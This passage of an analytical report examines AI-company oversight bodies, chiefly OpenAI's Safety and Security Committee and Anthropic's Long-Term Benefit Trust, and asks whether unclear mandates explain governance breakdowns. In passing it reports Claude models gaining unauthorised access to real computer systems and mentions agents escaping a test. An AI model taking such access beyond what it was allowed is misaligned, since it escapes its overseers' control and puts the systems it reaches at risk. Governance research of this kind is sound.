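On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He doesn't sit on the company's board, so his appointment met the requirement for a second nonprofit-only director about six weeks before the deadline. It also corrected one of the failings that Not For Private Gain had identified in its September review.

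Christiano (2026) was unusually blunt about AI risk for someone joining a company's oversight body. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he estimated a 4% chance of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and a 15% chance within three years. He described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. He didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

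He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it "rises to the occasion". He wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

*OpenAI Report Card* suggested that the timing of Christiano's appointment made it look like a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI certainly needed to reassure people, but a company that wanted only to do that would be unlikely to choose someone who puts such high odds on disaster. Christiano has technical knowledge that the committee needs, and he would attract a great deal of attention if he resigned in protest.

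Christiano still has only one vote. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman remain on the committee with him and Kolter, three of the five members also serve on the company's board. By his own test, outsiders must be able to verify what OpenAI does, which is difficult while the committee's terms and most of its decisions are private.

### The dismissed researchers' letter

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they wrote to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because these bodies were responsible for safety oversight. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three researchers argued that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

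OpenAI gave a different account, accusing the three of a "breach of trust" and saying that an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers disputed the accusations. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluation group, during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter described him as trying to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said board members and senior executives knew about this work. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email using access she had asked IT to remove, and she reported it within minutes.

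Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is right without the investigation's evidence. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information, even from people with good intentions. But if the rules for working with METR were still unsettled, the researchers could reasonably complain that they had no way of knowing the limits.

They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, and set clear rules for working with external organisations. The company went ahead with the first request. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This is good evidence against the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end such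 partnerships, although it doesn't show whether employees still feel free to speak.

The letter also tested the limits of the committee's mandate. Dismissing an employee is normally management's decision, and the published terms don't let the committee reverse it. Rules about how safety staff share evidence with outside evaluators are much closer to the "safety and security processes and practices" that the committee oversees. The committee could therefore review those rules without deciding whether the three should get their jobs back.

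It also has a practical reason to do so. In 2023 the outside directors relied on Sutskever and Murati for evidence about Altman, and the current committee would need employees to come forward if managers left something out of a briefing. There is no public record of the committee replying to the letter.

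## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023–2026

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but the public doesn't know which other decisions need its agreement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust largely avoids that problem because it leaves decisions to the company's board. The trust has the right to choose four of the seven directors. It has had no public breakdown since 2023, but there is also no known case in which it made Anthropic do something the company didn't want to do.

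### How the trust gets its power

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public's interests against those of stockholders. When Anthropic announced the trust, it argued that this wasn't enough, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. They could still vote out a director who lawfully gave up profit for the public's sake. The company also expected AI to have very large effects on people who never do business with an AI developer and so can't bargain with one.

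In 2023 Anthropic amended its charter to add a special class of shares, Class T, and gave all of them to the trust. The shares let the trust elect and remove a set number of directors, but they carry no vote on general stockholder matters and almost no claim on the company's money.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the original timetable, which the three had helped draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years even if the company missed the milestones. Anthropic also created a seat for a director elected by its newer investors.

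An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which under Delaware law can serve an aim instead of particular people. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic, whose public purpose is to develop advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, responsibly strikes the balance required of a PBC. That balance includes stockholders' financial interests, so the trustees can't simply ignore profit, whereas OpenAI's directors have to ignore it when they decide a safety issue.

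The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees now choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year, so each trustee needs the others' support to stay on.

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and left several ways to change it. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which the lawyers described as a kind of "failsafe". The required majority grows as the trust gains power, but neither the lawyers nor Anthropic gave the percentages when they introduced the trust.

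### From one seat in five to four in seven

The trust was slow to elect directors. An earlier version, which Anthropic wrote into its investment documents in 2021, would have elected its first director in 2023, but Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data company Confluent, did not join the board until 2024. Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025.

Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and a deputy chief of staff in President Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board in early 2026. When Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined next, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority of the board.

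Anthropic did not say who had chosen Liddell, but it must have been the trust. Three of the board's seven members at the time held seats that stockholders fill: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, the investors' choice. The trust could have a majority only if it had appointed all four others.

| Stage | Directors in office | Chosen by the trust |
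|---|---|---|
| Last step of the 2023 plan | 5 | 3 |
| After Hastings joined, 2025 | 5 | 2 |
| After Liddell joined, early 2026 | 6 | 3 |
| After Narasimhan joined, before Kreps left in May 2026 | 7 | 4 |
| After Kreps resigned, May 2026 | 6 | 3 |

The larger board preserved the one-seat majority that the original plan gave the trust's directors, with four of seven seats instead of three of five. The trust lost that majority when Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter (loops, 2026). The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. For more than four months, Dario Amodei and the two other directors elected by stockholders could therefore have outvoted the trust's three.

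Nobody has reported a vote that split this way. The mandate clearly made the trustees responsible for filling the seat, but they were slow to do so. As loops pointed out, an unpublished voting agreement may limit whom they can appoint, which could explain some of the delay.

The trust may also have fallen behind earlier. Fundraising milestones could make a seat due sooner, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, so the second and third seats probably fell due well before the four-year limit. A careful search for directors takes time, but the right to a seat has no effect on board votes until the trust fills it.

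### The trustees

The first trustees came mainly from AI safety, global development and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good:

- Jason Matheny, head of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government
- Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chair of the trust
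- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, which supported effective altruist projects
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, who joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2026

Of the five original trustees, only Shah remains. Matheny and Christiano had already left by January, when Anthropic (2026) announced that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining. Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a defence and foreign policy think tank, was already a trustee. In July, Anthropic (2026) added Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis.

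Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined the trust in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). That left one seat open. For most of the year, the trust seems to have had only three trustees, though it had the right to choose most of the board of Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May.

The trustees' backgrounds at first seemed to shift towards law and national security. Since Cuéllar left in August, the four trustees have had backgrounds in global health, security, economics and physics. None of them built a career in AI safety, although Anthropic's share prospectus lists it first among the trustees' areas of expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

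That may be less of a problem than it sounds. Bernanke and Fontaine probably know more than most safety researchers about who would make a strong director, and a director can ask specialists about test results. But the trustees also advise Anthropic on AI's risks, and have to judge whether the directors they chose are handling those risks well. It would help if at least one trustee could read a model's safety evaluation and notice what was missing. Stubbs, who uses AI in his research every day, may come closest.

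Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer about seven months after the company presented him as an independent trustee. Trustees who can hope for a senior job at Anthropic have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even if they hold no shares, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he went easy on the company. A waiting period before a trustee could join the company would weaken this incentive.

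### What the trust could do about a release

In the hypothetical case of the disputed cyberattack tests, Anthropic's trustees could not order the four-week delay. They could advise the company to wait, ask a director to raise the matter, or replace directors afterwards. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers described a veto when explaining the trust's powers.

Other descriptions of the trust give it a bigger role. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can block important decisions. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Shah has described the role more narrowly, as appointing directors who will balance the company's commitments. These accounts are consistent if the trust blocks decisions by acting through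 directors, but a reader could easily think that the trustees approve models.

The trust has a right to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. The examples loops gives are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of Anthropic's shares. The notice presumably gives trustees time to object and, if necessary, to replace directors who support the plan. With control of a majority of the board and enough warning, trustees would come close to having a veto over a sale. Replacing directors would be a slow and drastic way to stop a product launch, and an ordinary launch doesn't resemble either example of an action that requires notice.

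Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards for increasingly capable models, has also given the trust a consultative role. The first version, published in September 2023, required the board to approve any changes after consulting the trust. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and another executive decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release, then informed the board and the trust before going ahead. Trustees could have objected at that point, but they had no vote. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and later versions may divide these responsibilities differently.

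This design avoids the arguments about scope that hurt Axon's ethics board and could still trouble OpenAI's committee. The trust's directors can vote on a military contract or a new training method without anyone first classifying it as a safety matter. They also vote before the company acts, and they have better access to information than the outside advisers at Google or Axon had.

But somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept for how much money, and the trust's design only defers that decision to the board. In its announcement of the trust, Anthropic said it did not expect trustees to intervene in "ordinary commercial strategy". It also hoped they would give leaders an incentive to evaluate models carefully for catastrophic risks "rather than prioritizing being the first to market". But whether to be first to market is itself a question of commercial strategy.

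The law gives directors little help with this, since a court would probably protect them whether they delayed a model or released it. Mowshowitz gives an example of such a choice. In his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. That is a judgement about both public danger and competitors.

Narasimhan and Liddell currently make up the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The trust appointed both to the board. Narasimhan has relevant experience from overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. But a drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new medicine, whereas Anthropic's directors may have to tell their own company to wait.

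The trustees can face the same question when they assess the board. If directors approve a release over the objections of safety staff and nothing goes wrong, the trustees have to decide whether the directors judged the risk well or were lucky. They can't settle this from a duty to ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances" its aims, and five trustees could disagree about it just as seven directors could.

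### The critics' case

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made the main argument against the trust. It argued that Anthropic had not published the trust's details, that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, and that the company had not shown that trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. The Information likewise noted that an "unspecified supermajority" of shareholders could modify the trust.

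The missing percentage affects how easily shareholders could override the trust. If 90% of shares had to vote for a change, a few sympathetic holders could protect the trust. If the figure were 60%, a handful of large investors might be able to remove its powers after one unwelcome decision. Trustees who knew this might avoid such a decision, and outsiders would then never see the override used.

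According to loops, the charter in force in early October had no clause that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had kept private, so loops called on the company to publish both that agreement and the voting agreement. On October 22, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

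Anthropic and its lawyers had a reasonable case for the override. Nobody had tried this design at an AI company, the trustees choose their own successors, and a trust that nobody could correct might be incompetent or worse. The rising majority was supposed to make changes harder as the technology became more dangerous and the company learned from experience. But none of this required Anthropic to keep the percentage secret, and investors and the public could have judged the compromise better if they had known it.

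Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that rated Anthropic's arrangement above OpenAI's but concluded that Anthropic's had not resolved the tension between mission and money. Fortune called the investors' power to end the arrangement a "kill switch".

Enforcement is another weakness. Morley and colleagues wrote that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. They presented this as a way to hold trustees accountable, but it makes the trustees accountable mainly to the people whose decisions they are supposed to check. A member of the public who thought the trustees were neglecting safety would have no obvious way to sue.

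Anthropic's stock market listing in November probably made it easier for stockholders to sue directors over how they balance the company's aims. The stake they need to sue fell from 2% of the shares, worth about $19 billion at the May valuation, to $2 million. Many more investors can now sue, although most would probably do so over lost profits.

Trustees also depend on the company for information. Their agreement with Anthropic lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. This right is broad, but the company can refuse some requests, for example to protect confidential customer information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Both exceptions are sensible, but the first could keep trustees from learning how a military agency was using Claude. As with OpenAI's committee, the right is also of little use against problems the trustees haven't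 heard about.

In Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report, Daniela Amodei wrote of the company's progress towards its mission that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith" (Anthropic, 2026). The report ends with a commentary from the trust, which at least gives trustees a regular opportunity to speak to the public. Bahl and Robinson praised the leadership's commitment to safety when they left. Their praise deserves some weight because they had seen the company from inside, but it appeared in an Anthropic press release, where a departing trustee would be unlikely to complain.

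### The disputes of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic faced several decisions that involved both risk and strategy. In June it temporarily withdrew its Mythos and Fable models during a disagreement with the Trump administration about the models' cybersecurity. It was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models. 杨 mentions both disputes in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, a Chinese report on Bernanke's appointment, but doesn't say that the trust played a part in either.

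On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company later described changes to its alignment and security work and planned an independent review with METR, which also worked on OpenAI's investigation.

The trustees may have been heavily involved in all of this. They advise the company privately, which can work well, particularly when advisers can replace most of the board. But outsiders can't tell whether the advice affected the company's decision. If the trustees urged Anthropic to withdraw the models after managers had already decided to, their advice changed nothing. If managers resisted until the trustees insisted, there would be a strong case that the trust worked. The public evidence is consistent with either account, and also with nobody having asked the trustees.

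The trust has not failed, but it hasn't passed a known test either. Anthropic hasn't dissolved it, its members haven't resigned together in protest, and nobody has publicly reversed one of its decisions. The same was true of OpenAI's nonprofit board until the week it removed Sam Altman. A real test would probably begin if a director chosen by the trust voted against something management badly wanted, or if the trustees removed a director management wanted to keep.

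### The stock market listing

Anthropic's decision to sell shares to the public is the closest thing to a documented test. The company submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026) and filed a public version in October. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). On November 19 the shares opened 34% above the sale price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

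Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), confirmed that directors chosen by the trust would hold a majority of the authorised seats. It also stated that a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders would receive a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim was to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. None of Anthropic's leaders had held extra voting power before.

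Employees other than the founders would get their own class of shares, Class E, with votes on "certain limited matters". According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, control of the failsafe has passed to them. In 2023 the worry was that investors could abolish the trust if it cost them money. Abolishing it now looks much harder without the founders' support, but the founders include the chief executive and the president, whose decisions the trust's directors are supposed to oversee.

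Whether this is an improvement depends on which group seems more likely to put money or ambition ahead of safety. The founders set up the trust voluntarily and have staked more of their reputations on the mission than a pension fund has. Employees could also check the founders, who apparently need their votes. But at OpenAI, nearly the whole staff sided with the chief executive against the board within three days, so a trust in conflict with popular founders could not count on employees' support.

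The trustees may well have agreed to these changes. Under the rules Morley and colleagues described, once the trust could elect a majority of the board, a material change to its rights needed either the trustees' consent or a supermajority of stockholders, and no one has reported that stockholders overrode the trustees. If the trustees did consent, they accepted a large concession to the founders, and a public explanation would be rare direct evidence of how they use their position.

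Investors can still influence Anthropic without controlling its board. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, while Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. A director who wanted to delay a model might have to consider whether the lost revenue would put some of Google's funding at risk. The trust's right to choose directors doesn't directly protect against such a contract, although the directors it chooses could vote against signing one.

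The trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reported that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

The founders' extra votes will end once most of the founders have left the company. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board would also divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, an arrangement companies have often used to resist hostile takeovers. It could also slow the trustees if they wanted to replace several directors at once, unless they kept the power to remove directors before their terms ended.

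## Whether unclear mandates explain the breakdowns

An unclear mandate explains a breakdown only if the company and the oversight body disagreed about the unclear part. Google's external council, for example, had a vague task, but it ended in a dispute over one of its members. The mandate must also have been unclear, not just weak. A mandate covers scope, power, standard, information and enforcement, so a critic could blame almost any failure on some part of it, which would make the explanation impossible to disprove.

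DeepMind has two rows in the table because its ethics board and its health panel had very different terms.

| Body | Scope | Power | Standard | Information | Enforcement | Trigger of conflict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | AGI, reportedly | Control of the technology, reportedly | Unpublished | Unknown | A contract, reportedly | None known | No known decision |
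| DeepMind's health panel | Anything in DeepMind Health | Inspect, publish, recommend | None until 2018, then 12 principles | Almost unrestricted | Publicity | Streams app's move to Google | Google disbanded it |
| Google's council (ATEAC) | "Complex challenges" under the AI Principles | Advise | The AI Principles | No stated rights | None | Staff protest against a member | Google cancelled it after nine days |
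| Axon's ethics board | Police technology with ethical risks | Advise, after a promised consultation | Largely members' own judgement | Confidential briefings | Speaking out, resigning | Announcement of Taser drones for schools | Nine of 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the drone |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Selected posts, plus advice on policy | Binding on posts, advisory on policy | Meta's rules and human rights law | Answers from Meta | Publicity | Several, including the 2025 rule changes | Meta obeys rulings but has cut the budget |
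| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | The whole company | Dismiss the chief executive | The mission | Mostly what managers reported | Legal control | Distrust of Altman | Altman returned in five days, and most of the board left |
| OpenAI's SSC | "Safety and security" | Halt releases, plus an approval right of uncertain reach | The mission only | Board meetings and reports | State attorneys general and a court | Hugging Face attack | Two formal requests for delay, role in the attack unknown |
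| Anthropic's LTBT | Choice of most directors | Elect and remove them | A balance of mission, profit and other interests | On request, with exceptions | The company and some stockholders | None known | No public breakdown or known test |

The clearest mandates did not reliably prevent failure. OpenAI's board had undisputed power to dismiss Altman, but its decision was reversed after five days. Members of DeepMind's health panel knew exactly what they couldn't do. The SSC's mandate contains some of the most disputed wording in the table, yet the committee hasn't visibly failed. Axon was the only company that fell out with its oversight body over what a written promise covered.

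### Comparisons inside one company

Companies differ in their finances, leaders and products as well as their mandates. Comparing two decisions at the same company removes some of those differences.

The clearest comparison is Meta's Cambodian case, in which the company obeyed its Oversight Board's binding decision about Hun Sen's video but declined the same members' advisory recommendation to suspend his accounts.

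Binding power seems to matter, but Meta had chosen in advance to be bound only on decisions that were easier to accept. Suspending a prime minister's account is a bigger step than removing one video, and Meta might have followed many of the rulings even if they had been advisory. Both halves of the mandate are also fairly clear, so this is evidence about the effect of power rather than ambiguity.

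Axon's board advised on face recognition and on the Taser drone under the same operating principles, and Axon was free to ignore the advice both times. The company largely accepted the advice on face recognition and overrode the advice on the drone. The mandate hadn't changed, so it can't explain the difference. Axon's differing interest in the two products is a better explanation. Face matching was only a possible future product, while Smith had favoured the drone for years.

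The mandate does help explain why nine members resigned over the drone, since they believed Axon had broken its promise to consult them.

OpenAI's case is harder to interpret because so much changed at once. In 2023 its directors had almost unlimited power over the company, but no written grounds for using it and little independent information. The SSC now has an explicit power to halt releases, access to the company's board meetings and a standard that excludes profit, and no comparable crisis has followed.

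Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, argue that OpenAI's new structure largely repeats the old one, because nonprofit directors who choose their own successors still control the company. They expect less conflict in the short run, but for reasons other than better drafting. Whoever picked the new directors presumably expected them to behave differently from their predecessors. Competitors have also caught up, so holding OpenAI back would do the public less good, and engineers could take a blocked project to another company.

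They may underrate the power over releases. Kolter reported no pushback on releases, where the mandate is clearest, and the main uncertainty is about internal testing, where the wording is loose. This is what one would expect if clear mandates mattered, although two formal requests for delay are very little evidence.

### Staff, investors and partners who can leave

The best-developed rival explanation is that a company's leaders and overseers can't defy the people it depends on. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how market pressure leads companies to abandon their social commitments. Tallarita (2023) had already applied the idea to AI companies in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, arguing that they need so much cash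 that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive".

The Harvard chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic limited shareholders' influence over their boards but didn't protect the boards from a more powerful group, which it calls "superstakeholders". These are people and companies that gain from growth like investors but can also halt the work by leaving, whereas an ordinary shareholder who disagrees with the board can usually only complain, sue or sell. Startups rarely have enough cash to pay for scarce researchers and computing power, so they create superstakeholders by paying partly in shares or rights to future profits.

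Dependence on outside money and computing power explains OpenAI's 2023 crisis better than it explains any other case. During the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the company's shares at zero. A sale that closed in February 2024, after Altman's return, valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Clearer grounds for dismissing him would not have given the directors another supplier of computing power.

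The claim about dependence is stronger than the claim about profit. The chapter concedes that outsiders may never fully understand what happened, and Sutskever denied that his shares had influenced him. Staff also don't always push a company towards profit. In 2018, Google's employees used the same kind of leverage to end a military contract.

Dependence on employees, investors or partners does not explain the Axon case well, because there is no public sign that any of them would have left if Smith had waited a few weeks. The threat to leave came from the board's own members, and it helped stop the drone.

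### Information that managers control

An oversight body can have clear authority to make a decision and still not know that the decision needs to be made. Schuett and colleagues point out that many company directors work part-time and rely on what managers tell them. They suggest directors need an independent ally inside the company, such as an internal audit team. Outside advisers see less of the company's daily work than directors do, so they presumably need such an ally even more.

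Meta's cross-check programme fits this explanation best, because the Oversight Board had the right to ask about it but didn't know that it existed.

Unclear mandates explain the breakdown of DeepMind's health panel least well. Its members saw the danger from Alphabet well before Streams moved to Google, and Axon's board also heard about the drone announcement beforehand. Members of both bodies knew enough to object but couldn't stop the companies.

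Information is one of the five parts of a mandate, so this explanation overlaps with the one about ambiguity. If a company promises to report "serious" incidents, managers can honestly disagree with the body about which ones count. A rule to report every loss of control over a model would remove much of that disagreement. But clearer wording doesn't stop a manager from concealing an incident or lying about one. A more precise rule on safety reviews would have made it easier to check what Altman allegedly told Murati about the lawyers' advice, but someone would still have had to check it.

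### Who the members are

Disputed membership is the obvious explanation for the failure of Google's council, since staff began organising against Kay Coles James's appointment before the council had done anything. In an article in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti argues that diverse members aren't enough, because a board's decisions must also be able to constrain Google's pursuit of profit. This is a convincing criticism of the council's design, but the protesters didn't make it.

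Fried and Reiter offer a broader version of the membership explanation. They focus on "guardians", people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who answer only to themselves. They know of only three companies with sharply conflicting investors and guardians: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Fried and Reiter think guardians may not only do too little, as critics usually worry, but also do too much, harming both investors and the mission.

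When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave an independent board primary responsibility for the company's social mission and "brand integrity", while Unilever kept control of financial and operational matters. For about twenty years, the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli licensee. The next year, against the board's wishes, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

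Ending a licence plausibly concerns both social mission and operations, so the division of power was at least as blurred as the one between risk and strategy at an AI company. Yet it had lasted for two decades. Fried and Reiter stress that nobody in 2000 would have imagined what the original directors' successors would do with their powers, and the politics around the company had also changed. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Even so, the case is hard to reconcile with the idea that ambiguity is enough to cause a breakdown.

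Membership explains Meta's rule changes of January 2025 badly. No dispute about the board's members prompted Zuckerberg to announce them without consulting it.

### Bodies created for show

The most cynical explanation is that companies never meant some of these bodies to constrain them. Critics call this practice "ethics washing". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, uses the term for cases where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint".

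Ben Green makes the fullest case for this view in the introductory article of *Technology Ethics in Action*. He argues that companies adopt abstract principles, give their ethics boards no authority to veto projects, and use both to fend off regulation. If so, the vagueness may be useful to the companies rather than a mistake. An ethnography of Silicon Valley that Green cites found that companies looked for ethical practices "which the organization is not yet doing but is capable of doing", meaning fairly inexpensive ones.

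The word "ethics" makes a board's mandate easier to misunderstand because people in technology companies use it to mean at least four things: moral justice, corporate values, legal risk and compliance. An adviser who joins an ethics board expecting to discuss whether a product should exist may be disappointed to find that the company's lawyers expect advice on avoiding a lawsuit, even if neither side lied.

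Green's clearest example of deliberate vagueness comes from a government body, the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had four ethicists among its 52 members. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the group, was asked to draft "red lines" that AI should never cross, but industry representatives had them removed. He called the resulting guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted, and deliberately vague". Losing the argument may have colored his account, but he took part in the drafting, and no comparable insider has described how the seven mandates were drafted.

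Among the seven cases, this explanation fits the end of Google's council best. The dispute over James explains why staff protested. If Google wanted the council mainly to help its own reputation, that would also explain why it dropped all the members as soon as they brought bad publicity. Bryson, a member of the council, rejected that account of Google's motives. The explanation fits OpenAI's nonprofit board worst, since a company that wanted a board only for appearances would be unlikely to let it dismiss the chief executive.

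Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns critics against treating all ethical work as a façade. She defends moral philosophy as a way to question a company's practices, including its self-regulation. van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, agrees that critics shouldn't confuse ethics with companies' use of it. But he sees how easily companies misuse ethics as a sign of weakness in how people practise it, particularly their reliance on abstract principles.

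Ambiguity could still be a cause under Van Maanen's argument, because a vague standard is easier to ignore whether the company wrote it that way on purpose or by accident. A careless company can accept clearer wording, as DeepMind did when its health panel proposed 12 principles, but one that wants the vagueness will resist it. OpenAI's failure to define "safety and security" in public could be a sign of such resistance or of ordinary legal caution.

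### How much is left for ambiguity

Ambiguity was probably a major cause of the mass resignation at Axon, although it didn't cause Smith's decision to announce the drone. It may also have worsened the breakdowns at Google, where the council had no defined task that staff could judge it by, and at OpenAI, where the directors had no published rule they could accuse Altman of breaking. Ambiguity explains little about DeepMind's health panel or the Oversight Board, because the members of both understood what they couldn't do.

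Unclear terms therefore seem to affect how a conflict unfolds more than whether it starts. A company that badly wants to launch something has a reason to override its advisers however clear their mandate is. If the mandate is unclear, the company can also deny breaking any promise, and the advisers have to argue about the wording before the product.

### When vagueness helps

Nobody can list every future risk of a new technology, so a body with a short, precise list of duties could see a serious danger develop and have no right to act. DeepMind's health panel benefited from having no fixed agenda, because a panel confined to data security might never have asked what would happen if Alphabet overruled DeepMind's promises.

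Lawyers face the same problem when they write a company's purpose into its charter. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman on how hard it is to make such a clause both a meaningful commitment and flexible enough to be useful. The coalition Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI's terms under-defined the SSC's powers, but Fried and Reiter think the same loose wording could give the committee a veto over a wide range of decisions, because many AI projects involve safety and security issues.

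Both readings are reasonable, and which one prevails depends on who interprets the mandate. A committee that decides what counts as a safety issue can use vague wording to take up risks that nobody foresaw, such as agents escaping from a test, but managers with that authority can use the same wording to keep those risks away from the committee. Even a committee with the right to interpret its own scope can't take up a problem until it hears about it.

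A loose standard can also help members agree. Van Maanen recalls the experience of Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin on an American research ethics commission in the 1970s. Its members had very different moral and religious backgrounds but could usually agree about what to do in a particular case. They began to disagree when they turned to the principles behind their answers. A company that insisted on a complete written standard before its board started work might never get one.

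A flexible mandate that lets members respond to an unexpected danger also lets them pursue causes that the company never agreed to support, as Ben & Jerry's found. The argument for vagueness also applies mainly to a body's scope. It is much harder to see how a body benefits from uncertainty about whether the company must wait for its answer, because the company usually controls the launch.

### The limits of seven cases

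These seven bodies are well documented partly because several of them failed, so it is risky to look for a feature that the failures share.

Studying only the oversight bodies that failed cannot show whether vague mandates made failure more likely, because vague mandates may be just as common among the bodies that survived. Suppose 40 companies have oversight bodies with vague mandates and ten have bodies with clear ones. If eight of the vague bodies and two of the clear ones fail, 80% of the failed bodies had vague mandates, even though both groups failed at the same rate of one in five. Nobody has the equivalent figures for real AI companies. Including the Oversight Board and Anthropic's trust helps a little, because neither has collapsed, but seven cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

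Hindsight is also a problem, because it is easy to call a clause unclear once two sides have fought over it. Axon's promise to consult its board looked clear enough until the drone announcement. A fairer test would be to have lawyers who didn't know what had happened rate each mandate, and then compare their ratings with the outcomes.

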